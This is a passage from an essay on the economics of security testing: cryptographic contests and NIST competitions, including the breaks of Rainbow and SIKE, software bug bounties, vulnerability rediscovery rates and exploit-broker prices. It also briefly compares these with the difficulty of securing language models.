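Contests to break a cipher usually have rules that are unfair to the attacker. Cryptographers assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except the key, and they count any result that weakens the system as a successful attack. A company running a contest, however, may publish only some encrypted text and demand the original. The designers of a cipher called FEAL did this in the mid-1980s. Nobody won, but cryptographers later broke FEAL repeatedly, using several methods.

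Another is that nobody controls the analysis. If ten people each spend 100 hours on a contest, they may all try the same things, and they may not be competent. Schechter's and Ozment's schemes have the same problem, because they don't show how many people searched either.

Schneier's third reason is that prizes are poor incentives. At $125 an hour, a rate he considered conservative, $10,000 pays for 80 hours of work, not enough to read the code properly. A prize of $1 million pays for 8,000 hours, but the analyst may find nothing, or someone else may win the prize. Skilled analysts can earn more by charging for their time, or can study a famous system and publish the results.

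A mailing-list post, *Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998), added that a successful attacker might not claim the prize, because waiting until the product is on sale and then using the flaw could pay far more.

The messaging company Telegram later ran contests much like those Schneier had criticised. In December 2013 it offered $200,000 to anyone who could extract a secret from its founder's encrypted messages. Contestants could read the intercepted traffic, but they couldn't alter it or take over Telegram's server, as a real attacker might. Moxie Marlinspike, who designed a rival system, responded with a deliberately weak protocol and challenged Telegram's developers to break it under the same rules. Within days a Russian programmer found a flaw in Telegram's protocol that would have let the server read supposedly secret chats. The flaw fell outside the contest's rules, but Telegram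 paid him $100,000. The contest ended in March 2014 without a winner. A second contest offered $300,000 and gave attackers more freedom, but it also ended without a winner in 2015. Academic cryptographers published further weaknesses in the protocol in 2021.

The factoring contests did guide the choice of key sizes, so they look at first like a counterexample. Schneier called RSA's challenges fair and good because researchers already wanted to factor large numbers and the contests only drew attention to the work. Later events support him. A team factored the 768-bit number in December 2009, after the $50,000 prize for it had ended. The team estimated that 1,024 bits would be about a thousand times harder and advised users to abandon that length within three or four years. NIST told federal agencies to stop signing with 1,024-bit keys after 2013.

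What made these contests informative was the series of successes. Factoring the published number is the same task as breaking a real key of that length, and each winning team reported its method and its cost. Others could then extrapolate. The running time of the best published method for ordinary computers, the number field sieve, grows roughly as

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)),

where N is the number to factor. Researchers who factored an 829-bit number in February 2020 used about 2,700 core-years, meaning the work of 2,700 processor cores for a year. By the formula, 1,024 bits should take about 200 times as much, or some 540,000 core-years, which a government or a large company could afford. The $100,000 prize for 1,024 bits was still unclaimed when the contest closed, but the results at smaller sizes were enough to show that this length was becoming unsafe.

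### Competitions between designs

NIST announced in January 1997 that it would replace DES through an open competition for an Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Entrants had to publish their designs in full. NIST accepted fifteen ciphers as candidates. Other cryptographers broke one of them, MAGENTA, during the conference at which its designers presented it. Schneier, whose team had entered Twofish, offered $10,000 for the best outside criticism of it. His rules did not require a break, so most of his own objections to cryptographic challenges did not apply to the prize. In October 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen.

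NIST has since used the same procedure for hash functions and for post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers but should resist attack by quantum ones. A large quantum computer could factor numbers quickly enough to break RSA.

| Competition | Entries accepted | Later rounds | Known breaks | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES, 1997–2000 | 15 | 5 | At least 3 in the first round, none among the finalists | Rijndael |
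| SHA-3 hash function, 2007–2012 | 51 | 14, then 5 | 10 that their designers withdrew as broken in the first round, and serious weaknesses in others | Keccak |
| Post-quantum, from 2016 | 69 | 26, then 15 | 33 by 2023 | Four in 2022, a fifth in 2025 |
| Additional post-quantum signatures, from 2022 | 40 | 14, then 9 | Several within weeks of publication | None yet |

The count of 33 comes from cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein's 2023 paper *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*. It includes designs whose smallest version turned out to be weaker than NIST's minimum, even if nobody could carry out the attack in practice. Attacks broke 21 of the 69 designs during the first round, which lasted about a year. Over roughly the next four years, they broke another 12, a quarter of the designs that had survived the first year of public attack.

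Rivalry motivates much of the effort to find weaknesses. In an online exchange, Thaddée Tyl argued that every competitor wants to win, so rivals will eliminate any weak design by publishing its flaws. Bernstein (2020) replied that competitions miss some flaws. Rijndael's designers had assumed that looking up a value in a table always takes the same time. On real processors, the time depends on which values are already in fast memory, and an attacker who measures the delays can sometimes work out the key. According to Bernstein, nobody pointed this out publicly until years after Rijndael became the AES standard.

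Rivals have a strong motive to report flaws that would disqualify a design, but much less reason to report a flaw that their own entry shares. Several AES finalists also used table lookups. Programmers have since written versions of AES that avoid them, and many processors now have built-in AES instructions, so the cipher itself has remained usable.

### Rainbow and SIKE

Two of the post-quantum entries failed very late. Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt published Rainbow, a digital signature scheme, in 2005, and NIST made it one of three signature finalists in July 2020. A digital signature lets anyone check who produced a message and that nobody has altered it. In Rainbow, the public key is a set of quadratic equations and a signature is a solution to them. The equations look random, but the signer knows their hidden structure, two nested layers that make them easy to solve.

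Ward Beullens, then at IBM Research, published his attack on Rainbow in February 2022. He began with a random guess. For about one guess in sixteen, part of the hidden structure satisfied extra linear conditions, which left a much smaller set of quadratic equations to solve. A solution revealed part of the inner layer, and the rest of the secret key followed quickly. For the smallest version in Rainbow's second-round submission, the whole attack took an average of 53 hours on a laptop. Larger keys would have restored some security but sacrificed the efficiency that had made Rainbow attractive. Beullens had already weakened the scheme with better attacks in 2020.

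SIKE let two parties agree on a secret key, and its public keys were unusually small. It developed an idea that David Jao and Luca De Feo had published in 2011. On 5 July 2022 NIST kept SIKE for a fourth round of study. On 30 July Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published a program that recovered a key for SIKE's smallest proposed version in about an hour on one processor core.

The secret in SIKE is a path from one elliptic curve to another, made up of many small steps called isogenies. Each party must also publish where its secret path sends certain points, so that both can arrive at the same key. Researchers had found attacks that used these points against unusual variants of the scheme, but not against SIKE itself.

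Castryck and Decru used the points to check guesses about the path one piece at a time. They combined curves into a two-dimensional object that, according to a 1997 theorem by the mathematician Ernst Kani, splits apart in a recognisable way if the guess is right. The smallest version used a path of 137 steps with about three choices at each. Guessing the whole path at once would mean searching roughly 3^137, or 10^65, possibilities, but checking it in pieces took only hundreds of tests.

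Microsoft offered $50,000 in 2021 for breaking a reduced version of SIKE. The prize went unclaimed for about a year, until the new program solved the puzzle in about six minutes. During that year, an observer would have seen no sign that the scheme was close to being broken. The mathematics had been in print for 25 years, but few people knew both Kani's theorem and the cryptographic problem.

Neither failure seems to have harmed users, because NIST had not standardised either scheme. Google and Cloudflare had tested SIKE on real connections in 2019, but they combined it with an established method, so an eavesdropper would have had to break both. Still, Rainbow had lasted 17 years before it was broken, and the idea behind SIKE had lasted 11. In April 2024 Yilei Chen announced a quantum attack on lattice problems, the mathematical basis of most of the designs NIST had chosen. Other researchers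 found a fatal error in it eight days later, but in the meantime nobody could say with confidence that those designs were safe.

### How a contest can add risk

Design competitions owe part of their reputation to the failure of Dual EC, a random number generator used to make keys, which NIST standardised in 2006 without a competition. The next year, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret that let them predict its output. Documents leaked in 2013 suggested that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had done so. In a 2018 talk with Tanja Lange, Bernstein contrasted Dual EC with AES and SHA-3, which came from competitions.

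In *Cryptographic competitions*, Bernstein (2024) starts from the official review of Dual EC but does not accept that competitions are safe. He is concerned that some of their procedures can create risks. He had organised a competition himself, CAESAR, which attracted 57 designs for combined encryption and authentication.

When a competition attracts more entries, its few skilled analysts have less time to study each one. Suppose that 10% of entries have a fatal flaw and that careful study finds 80% of those flaws. About 2% of the surviving designs will then be unsafe. If more entries arrive and the hurried analysts find only 40% of the flaws, the share rises to about 6%. A larger field may contain better designs, but the judges become worse at identifying them.

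Judging entries on speed creates another risk, because a designer can usually make a cipher faster by using fewer rounds of scrambling, which leaves a smaller margin against future attacks. Judges can measure speed exactly but can only estimate the margin. Rainbow and SIKE both fit this concern. Rainbow added a second layer to an older scheme to make it more efficient, and Beullens exploited the layering. SIKE's small keys helped keep it in the competition even though its mathematics was relatively new. AES is evidence against the concern. NIST chose Rijndael over Serpent, a slower finalist, although it judged Serpent's security margin to be high and Rijndael's to be adequate. No practical attack on the full Rijndael cipher has appeared in the 26 years since.

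A competition also gives its organiser power. DES came from a public call for designs in the 1970s, and its weakness was its key length, which IBM had shortened to 56 bits after discussions with the NSA. Open attacks by rivals could not remove this flaw because it was part of the specification.

### NIST's post-quantum standards in 2026

In August 2024, NIST published its first three final post-quantum standards: ML-KEM for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures (NIST, 2024). ML-KEM and ML-DSA both rely on lattices. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Issues Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition Report* notes that NIST chose HQC in 2025 as a backup to ML-KEM, to reduce its dependence on lattices.

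A fourth algorithm selected in 2022, the signature scheme Falcon, has taken longer to standardise. In June 2026, Cloudflare's *Why we cannot wait for better post-quantum signature algorithms* described a draft standard as imminent. In August, *Falcon without floating-point* (Prest, 2026) still called Falcon a future standard. Falcon's signing method normally uses floating-point arithmetic, which is difficult to program without leaking secrets through small differences in timing. Competitors missed a similar problem in Rijndael, but experts noticed Falcon's before standardisation.

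The separate competition for more signature schemes reached its third round on 14 May 2026. The round should last about two years, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Advances 9 PQC Algorithms for Third Review*. Smith (2026) lists the nine remaining schemes in *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Cryptography Candidates to Next Round of Standardization*. They include three relatives of UOV and UOV itself, the older scheme on which Rainbow was built. SQIsign also remains, and it uses isogenies but does not publish the extra points that made the attack on SIKE possible. The 2022 attacks thus eliminated particular schemes without discrediting the broader families they belonged to.

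Replacing older cryptography takes many years after a new standard is chosen. NIST published its final plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), in October. NIST will discourage the older public-key methods after 2030 and forbid them under its standards after 2035, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*. Earlier changes of this kind took 10 to 20 years. By June, ML-KEM already protected most of Cloudflare's traffic, but the company expected the new signature schemes to arrive too late for the first migration. A break discovered after deployment would therefore be far more expensive than the breaks of 2022.

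### Why cryptography is the favourable case

A cryptographic competition gives attackers a fixed target. Each team publishes an exact specification, and the rules define in advance what counts as a break, such as forging a signature on a new message after seeing many genuine signatures. Cryptographic schemes and language models both face an enormous number of possible attacks, but a model's developer cannot define every harmful answer in advance, and the model changes with each update.

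Checking a claimed break is usually easy. Anyone can multiply two primes and compare the result with the published number, or hash two files and see whether the hashes match, so Todd could let a program check SHA-1 claims. Theoretical attacks take more expertise to judge, but the attacker has to publish the argument, and specialists can then look for mistakes, as they did with Chen's.

The organisers can also drop a broken entry and keep the others instead of repairing it, so the process does not rely on repairs lasting, an assumption crucial to Majumdar and Chavan's theorems. Because this happens before the design is widely used, the break mainly hurts the people who proposed it. Analysts who break a design gain publications, invitations and academic jobs. Beullens became well known in the field, as did Castryck and Decru, and for most analysts that reward depends on publishing first.

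Intelligence agencies do not follow this custom. GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, claimed in a document released in December 1997 that it had invented public-key cryptography, as Schneier reported. Its staff had done the work in the early 1970s, before the public discovery. The IBM team behind DES knew by 1974 of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, and kept it secret at the NSA's request until Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who discovered it independently, published it around 1990. A public competition can make it more likely that somebody else will find and publish an agency's secret attack on the winner, but it can't show that no such attack exists.

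Cryptographers can also make attacks enormously harder while adding little work for users. DES has 56-bit keys and the smallest version of AES has 128-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try, so the 72 extra bits make exhaustive search take 2^72, or about 4.7 × 10^21, times as long. Deep Crack needed about four and a half days on average to find a DES key. A billion machines of the same speed would need about 60 billion years to find an AES key. AES still runs faster than DES on most computers.

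In the previous section's email example, a tenfold fall in the cost of attack forced the company to find and close flaws, or end compromises, ten times faster. A cipher's designer can offset the same fall by adding four bits to the key, which multiplies the number of possible keys by 16. No comparable setting exists for a language model's refusals or an agent's resistance to prompt injection.

The gap is narrower for RSA but still very large. Moving from 1,024-bit to 2,048-bit keys multiplies the attacker's work by about a billion, according to the number field sieve formula, while the user's slowest operation takes up to eight times as long. A large quantum computer would eliminate this advantage. It would do much less damage to symmetric ciphers such as AES, in which both sides share one key. MeriTalk reports that NIST still believes 128 bits of conventional strength will meet at least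 the lowest of its post-quantum security levels.

All of these figures assume that the attacker has no shortcut. SIKE also came in larger versions for users who wanted more security, and against the attacks known at the time, each should have been far harder to break than the one before. Castryck and Decru's first program broke the smallest version in about an hour and the largest in about 21 hours.

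## Software bug bounties and the rival buyers of exploits

Unlike cryptographers, who can discard a broken design before anyone relies on it, companies that make browsers or phones have to keep their products on sale while they repair flaws one by one and add new code. Many now pay outsiders to report flaws, and their experience is the longest test of whether this makes a complicated, changing product secure.

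Netscape, then the leading maker of web browsers, started the first well-known bug bounty in 1995. Few companies copied it, but brokers began to pay for vulnerabilities too. iDefense started in 2002, and the security firm TippingPoint opened its Zero Day Initiative in 2005. Mozilla dates its Firefox bounty to 2004. Google began paying for flaws in its Chrome browser in January 2010 and in its websites that November. HackerOne, which opened in 2012, runs bounties for other organisations, so they don't have to build their own systems for receiving reports and paying hackers.

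By 2016 Facebook, Microsoft and Apple all had bug bounty programmes, according to a list in Zhou and Hui's *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* (2026). They report that Google paid $17 million to more than 700 people in 2025, an average of about $24,000 each. But more than 80% of the Forbes Global 500 companies had no programme in 2021.

Zhou and Hui also compare the number of major breaches before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. It fell from nine to eight among companies with bounties and rose from 71 to 97 among the others. This is weak evidence that bounties work, because companies that run them differ in other ways. Many are technology firms, which probably found it easier to move their staff to remote work securely.

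### What browser makers got for their money

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013), the best-known early study, covers about three years of the Chrome and Firefox bounties. Google spent about $580,000 on 501 bounties in that period, and Mozilla spent about $570,000 on 190. Bounty hunters found 28% of the repaired vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. Others, such as the companies' own staff, therefore found most of the repaired flaws.

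Infopackets' *Google, Mozilla Save Cash with Bug Bounty Programs* reports that Google paid between $500 and $10,000 for a browser flaw, depending on the flaw, while Mozilla paid a flat $3,000. Google spent nearly the same total as Mozilla but paid about $1,160 per report on average, so it bought more than two and a half times as many. A small chance of a large reward may attract people as a lottery does. But the two browsers also differed in their code and popularity, so the comparison doesn't establish how much the pay scheme mattered.

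Network Computing gives the study's daily costs as $485 for Chrome's bounty programme and $658 for Firefox's, compared with about $500 for one developer on a browser security team. On that basis, Finifter and colleagues estimated that bounties were between 2 and 100 times as cost-effective as hiring. The comparison includes the rewards but not the wages of the staff who check reports and fix the flaws. Those wages matter more now, since several programmes closed in 2026 after AI tools multiplied the number of reports.

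The low cost partly reflects how little most hunters earn. The typical recipient in either programme had received only one reward, and hunting rarely paid as well as a full-time job. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Thomas Maillart and colleagues (2017) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne. They found that a researcher's chance of finding another bug in the same program fell quickly with each one found, and rewards did not rise fast enough to compensate. Researchers therefore had good reason to move to new programmes, where easy bugs remained. When a company receives fewer reports, its software may have fewer bugs, or its best hunters may have left.

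Higher rewards seem to bring in few extra reports. *Hacking for Good*, by Kiran Sridhar and Ming Ng (2021), uses HackerOne data to estimate that the price elasticity of supply is between 0.1 and 0.2, so a 1% higher reward brings 0.1% to 0.2% more reports. Suppose a company receives 100 reports a year and pays $1,000 for each. If it doubles the reward, it can expect between 107 and 115 reports. Its bill rises from $100,000 to between $214,000 and $230,000, so each additional report costs roughly $9,000 to $16,000. The estimate covers only the number of reports, and a higher reward might still persuade a skilled researcher to look for a more serious flaw.

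Mozilla's later figures show no obvious shortage of bugs. From 2017 to 2019 it paid $965,750 for 348 bugs, an average of $2,775. That is 83% more bugs than in the three years that Finifter and colleagues studied, at a slightly lower average price. But Firefox changed a great deal between the two periods, and the number of people searching it for bugs may have changed too. Researchers have to follow the same code as it ages to find out whether fixing bugs leaves fewer to find.

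### Whether the bugs run out

In 2004 Eric Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, looked for signs of depletion in four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1. His reasoning was that each release starts with a fixed number of flaws, N. If people find any remaining flaw at a constant rate b, the number of discoveries per month should fall along the curve

Nbe^(−bt),

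where t is the time since release. A falling curve would suggest that the stock was running out, while a flat one would suggest that it was too large for the discoveries to make a noticeable difference.

Neither a straight line nor this curve showed a statistically significant decline in any of the four systems. Rescorla also grouped vulnerabilities from many programs by the year they first appeared, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. When he pooled all 1,391 vulnerabilities, using a method he knew would exaggerate depletion, the half-life was about 2.5 years. At that rate, a quarter of the original vulnerabilities would remain after five years. Severe vulnerabilities disappeared no faster than the rest.

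Two years later, *Milk or Wine*, by Ozment and Schechter, reached a more hopeful conclusion. Rescorla had relied on a public database that often didn't list which older versions contained a flaw. Ozment and Schechter instead traced each flaw through the source code of OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers had long prioritized security. Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years, 87 had been present in the version released in May 1998. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second.

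They also fitted seven statistical models to the intervals between reports. Only one passed their tests, and it implied that people had found 67.6% of the old flaws, leaving about 42. Half of the 87 known flaws had taken at least 2.6 years to find, and the true median must be longer if others were still undiscovered.

The two studies disagree about whether the depletion of flaws is visible, but they agree that it is slow. Neither could measure how hard people were searching. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people submitting security repairs to Mozilla's code rose and fell in proportion to the number of repairs. A drop in repairs could therefore mean that people were doing less work, or that there were fewer flaws and so fewer people were needed to repair them. Much of OpenBSD's improvement also came from its developers' own inspections,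 so it is better evidence that sustained attention improves security than that bounties do.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox. They collected 263 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD and 1,630 in Firefox. In both programs, the number of known vulnerabilities per million lines of code generally fell from one release to the next. Part of the fall is an illusion, because a flaw introduced in 2019 had only about a year to enter their data, while one introduced in 2011 had nine. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that recent releases may look safer than they are.

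They found no steady improvement in newly written code. Old code can become safer while the whole product stays about as vulnerable as before, because each release brings new flaws, much as the list of attacks keeps growing in Majumdar and Chavan's model.

Even old code may still contain many bugs. *OpenBSD ftpd* (ai × security, April 2026) describes using an AI coding model to find a 29-year-old bug in OpenBSD's file-transfer server. The claim comes from one personal blog, and the bug may not be exploitable. If the claim is right, the bug survived the entire period covered by both OpenBSD studies.

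### When a repair disarms an attacker

A bounty can protect users long before every flaw is fixed, if it fixes the ones attackers know about or would soon find. Suppose a product has 1,000 equally hidden flaws and an attacker knows three of them. If the maker buys and fixes 100 flaws at random, the chance that it fixes all three is about 0.1%, so the attacker almost certainly still has a way in. If the product has only 20 flaws and the maker fixes 15, the chance rises to about 40%.

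In 2014, the security researcher Dan Geer proposed that the American government offer ten times any rival bid for every vulnerability and then publish what it bought. He argued that the plan's success depended on vulnerabilities being sparse, so that each purchase would noticeably shrink everyone's stock. If they were dense, the government would spend its money without disarming anyone.

Researchers cannot count the flaws that nobody has found, so they estimate how much different people's searches overlap from the rediscovery rate, which is how often people independently find the same flaw. A high rate suggests that they are finding flaws from the same small set.

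The rate also matters because publishing a repair can itself cause harm. Attackers can study the repair, work out the flaw and attack anyone who has not yet updated. Rescorla used a simple model to ask when disclosure is still worthwhile. Let C_pub be the cost of attacks after disclosure and C_priv the cost of secret attacks beforehand. Let p be the chance that a criminal will rediscover the flaw if its finder says nothing. Disclosure costs C_pub for certain. Silence costs nothing if no criminal finds the flaw and C_priv + C_pub if one does, because the secret attacks eventually lead to disclosure anyway. Disclosure is therefore cheaper when

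p > C_pub/(C_priv + C_pub).

If both costs are $1 million, p must exceed 50%. If automatic updates protect most users within days and reduce C_pub to $100,000, p only has to exceed about 9%. Updates were much slower in 2004, so Rescorla's doubts about disclosure were more reasonable then than they would be for a modern browser.

Estimates of the rediscovery rate differ widely. In 2005 Andy Ozment found that 14 of the vulnerabilities in a set of Microsoft security bulletins, or 7.69%, had more than one independent discoverer. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, an American research institute, used data on 207 exploits from a private group of vulnerability researchers. It estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection within a year. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average before someone disclosed the flaw.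 *Taking Stock*, a study from the same year by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,300 reported vulnerabilities, mostly in browsers and Android phones, and put the rate at 15% to 20% a year.

The studies conflict less than they seem to, because they followed different flaws and different searchers. The RAND data came from specialists whose business depended on finding flaws that others would miss. Any flaw that was easy to find would soon have dropped out of their collection. Ablon and Bogart also relied on public disclosures, so they would not have known if a foreign agency had found the same flaw and kept it secret, and their figure is probably too low as a result.

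Herr, Schneier and Morris counted people who reported the same flaw to its maker. Bounty hunters often use similar tools on the same famous products and look for whatever currently earns a reward, so they should find the same flaws more often than specialists working in secret. Their higher figure is a reasonable guide for flaws that a moderately skilled criminal might find, but the RAND figure seems closer for the exploits that governments buy.

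Rescorla's advice can reverse depending on which estimate is used. If the rates stay constant, the RAND figure gives a 25% chance of rediscovery within five years, and the midpoint of the other range gives 62%. Only the higher estimate justifies disclosure when the two costs are equal, but both do when fast updates lower the threshold to 9%.

In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) examined about 25,000 reports for Chromium, the project behind the Chrome browser, and 6,000 for Firefox. They counted a rediscovery when a different person reported a flaw already on file. They separated flaws in the stable versions most people use from those in development versions that mainly testers use.

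| Browser and version | Outside reporters | Flaws reported again by someone else | Average days to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium, stable | 1,297 | 8.63% | 81 |
| Chromium, development | 198 | 4.26% | 12 |
| Firefox, stable | 413 | 9.27% | 74 |
| Firefox, development | 285 | 12.37% | 103 |

These percentages are not annual rates, and when a developer repairs a flaw in 12 days, a second person has little time to find it. Stable Chromium had more than six times as many outside reporters as the development version, and its flaws stayed open nearly seven times as long, yet the share of rediscovered flaws was only twice as high. Atefi and colleagues infer that flaws are harder to find in stable versions. This is one of the better signs that bug hunting works, because it suggests that testers remove many of the easy flaws before most users receive the software.

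The same study, however, found significant differences between the types of flaw that outside hunters reported and the types that attackers exploited. We know only about the attacks that someone detected, so the true difference could be larger or smaller. Atefi and colleagues recommend that companies steer rewards towards the types that attackers exploit. If elasticity is as low as Sridhar and Ng estimate, changing which flaws earn a reward may do more good than paying more for all of them.

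### Brokers, governments and criminals

A bounty hunter who finds a serious flaw can often sell it elsewhere. Unlike iDefense, some brokers never tell the software's maker about the flaw, because they buy exploits for governments to use in secret. A government wants a tool that works reliably on current phones without alerting the owner, and building one can take far more work than an ordinary bug report, which only has to show that a flaw exists. Zhou and Hui note that in Apple's bounty program, too, a basic demonstration earns at most half of the maximum reward for a working exploit.

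Selling an exploit can be risky for both sides. A buyer cannot inspect an exploit fully without learning how it works, and a seller may secretly sell the same exploit to someone else. Leaked emails show that in 2013 the Italian spyware company Hacking Team bought an exploit for Adobe's Flash player for $45,000 and paid in three instalments. Instalments protect the buyer, who can stop paying if the software's maker repairs the flaw. A bounty that leads to a repair can therefore end a seller's income from an exploit already sold.

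Luca Allodi (2017), in *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, studied a leading Russian forum where criminals traded attack tools. Prices were similar to legitimate bounties or higher, but sellers introduced new exploits more slowly than many people had assumed. Criminals can keep using an old exploit because many victims never install the fix. A bounty therefore helps against these buyers only if users install the resulting fix.

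A second attacker can also get an exploit through theft. In October 2025 Peter Williams, a former manager at a subsidiary of the American defence contractor L3Harris, pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets from his employer. He had sold at least eight exploit components to a Russian broker. A government that keeps a flaw secret because it thinks others are unlikely to rediscover it should also consider the chance of theft.

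### What phone-exploit prices show

The most expensive exploits take over a phone without any action by its owner, usually through a message. Brokers publish some of their offers, which can be compared with Apple's bounty.

| Buyer | Date | What it asked for | Highest advertised offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zerodium, broker | 2015 | Control of an iPhone through a web page or message | $1 million |
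| Zerodium | September 2019 | Control of an Android phone without a click | $2.5 million |
| Apple | 2019 | Control of an iPhone without a click | $1 million before bonuses |
| Operation Zero, Russian broker | September 2023 | Control of an iPhone or Android phone | $20 million |
| Crowdfense, broker | April 2024 | Control of an iPhone without a click | $7 million |
| Advanced Security Solutions, broker | August 2025 | Control of any smartphone through a text message | $20 million |
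| Apple | November 2025 | An attack comparable to commercial spyware | $2 million, or over $5 million with bonuses |

Apple's basic reward in late 2025 was two-sevenths of Crowdfense's best offer from the year before and a tenth of the best offer from Advanced Security Solutions. Bonuses narrow the gap, but Apple pays them only for attacks that defeat Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people at high risk, or that exploit flaws in test versions of its software.

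Apple may not need to match the brokers' prices. It pays legally and lets researchers take public credit, and they don't have to wonder whom their work will be used against. It also pays smaller amounts for parts of an attack. A researcher who cares only about money would still prefer a broker, if the broker pays what it advertises.

This doubt is serious because most of the figures in the table are offers, not recorded sales. As Schechter argued, a sale puts an upper bound on the cost of breaking a phone. We learn as little from a $20 million offer that nobody accepts as from any other unclaimed prize, and a new broker may publish a huge figure mainly to attract attention.

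Offers for iPhone exploits rose sevenfold between Zerodium's 2015 prize and Crowdfense's 2024 price list, far more than inflation. Phones may have become harder to attack, which should raise the price of exploits and reduce the number sold. Demand from more governments could also explain the rise, but then the number sold should increase. Distinguishing between these explanations requires figures on how many exploits are sold.

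Google's threat researchers counted 17 zero-days that attackers used against mobile devices in 2023 and nine in 2024. This drop, alongside rising exploit prices, fits the view that phones became harder to attack. But two years is a short period, and the count includes only detected attacks, so it would also fall if attackers got better at hiding them.

Prices have not always risen. In September 2019 Zerodium began offering more for Android exploits than for iPhone exploits, and in May 2020 it announced that it would stop buying several kinds of iPhone exploit for a few months because it had received so many. High prices had probably drawn many researchers to the iPhone, who then produced more exploits than Zerodium's customers wanted. Apple had not made its phones easier to attack in those months.

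Both explanations are probably right. The number of brokers and their budgets suggest that demand has grown. The work has probably also become harder, because phone makers now isolate apps and messages from the rest of the system, so an attacker usually needs a chain of several exploits, each of which gets past one barrier. However, a sevenfold rise in price does not show that an iPhone is seven times as secure.

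Chains also make a bounty more effective, because repairing any one flaw breaks the chain. At the RAND rate, a secret flaw has a 5.7% chance of being discovered within a year, so a chain of four independent flaws has a 21% chance of losing at least one in that time. The attacker can keep spares, but must then find or buy more than four flaws. Hardening and bounties thus support each other, even when neither comes close to removing every flaw.

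### Subsidies, penalties and public buyers

Since private buyers have reasons to keep flaws secret, economists have asked whether governments should regulate or fund the trade. Kannan and Telang found that an unregulated broker almost always serves society less well than a volunteer system such as CERT's, because the broker has a motive to leak information about flaws. A broker that cannot leak does better, and under some conditions it beats the volunteer system. In their model, a public body that pays for reports and shares them with everyone always does better than a private broker.

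*Bug Bounty of Last Resort* (2021) considers a very large purchase programme, partly for start-ups and open-source projects that cannot afford their own bounties, and compares its cost with the losses from cybercrime. Those losses are a poor measure of the benefit, because criminals also steal passwords, trick employees and use flaws that victims could have repaired years ago. The programme would prevent only the losses caused by the flaws it bought, so its benefit again depends on the overlap between those flaws and the ones criminals would otherwise have used.

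Zhou and Hui's model adds a company that can search for flaws itself as well as pay a bounty. The company and the hackers compete to find a single flaw. Each party's chance of finding it first is

its own effort/(everyone's effort + d),

where d allows for the possibility that nobody finds it. A hacker who wins the race either reports the flaw or uses it, whichever pays more. The company would never offer more than it would lose from an attack, so it cannot win over a hacker whose buyer values the exploit above that loss. This is a serious limit in the phone market, where a government may gain much more from reading a dissident's messages than Apple would lose.

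In one numerical example, two attackers could each earn 210,000 from a flaw and twenty hackers could each earn 150,000. The company would lose 210,000 if someone used the flaw against it, and effort costs everyone the same. If the company offers no bounty, the model gives a 71% chance of an attack. If it offers 150,000, the twenty hackers report the flaw instead, and the chance of an attack falls to 58% as long as no new hackers join the search. The company reduces its own searching by about 17%, and the two remaining attackers search very slightly harder because they face less competition from the company. The company's expected total cost falls from about 192,000 to 185,000.

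Zhou and Hui prove that in their model a bounty always makes the system more secure but doesn't always save the company money. The company must offer the same reward to everyone. A reward large enough to win over would-be attackers also attracts people who would never have attacked, and the company has to pay them if they find the bug first. It may therefore choose a smaller reward, even though some hackers it could have won over will then attack. Zhou and Hui mention that Uber once paid $100,000 to a hacker who was extorting it, although its highest advertised reward was $10,000.

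A bounty payment transfers money from the company to the hacker, so society as a whole loses nothing. But the company counts the payment as a cost and so tends to offer too little. A company that is inefficient at finding its own bugs may search too much, to avoid paying bounties, while an efficient one may search too little, because it ignores the effort its searches could save hackers.

A government can encourage larger bounties by paying part of each reward or by fining companies for breaches. Both policies make the company more willing to offer a high reward, but they have opposite effects on its own searching:

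| Policy | Company that searches efficiently | Company that searches inefficiently |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | Searches too little | Searches too much |
| Subsidy for bounties | Offers a better reward but searches even less | Offers a better reward and searches less, as it should |
| Penalty for breaches | Offers a better reward and searches more, as it should | Offers a better reward but searches even more |

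Zhou and Hui call the two policies complementary because each can help where the other does harm. They recommend penalties for capable companies and subsidies for the rest. The European Union began funding bounties for open-source software in 2017, which fits their advice on subsidies, since many such projects have few people to search their code. Zhou and Hui also use the model to qualify Kannan and Telang's case for public funding, because a capable company might respond to public money by neglecting its own searches.

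The advice depends on the company suffering the full loss from a breach, which rarely happens. When customers bear much of the loss, even a company that is inefficient at finding flaws may search too little, and a penalty could correct that. Sparing weak companies from penalties, as the model suggests, could leave their customers with the least protection.

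## Smart contracts, where a flaw is worth the money it guards

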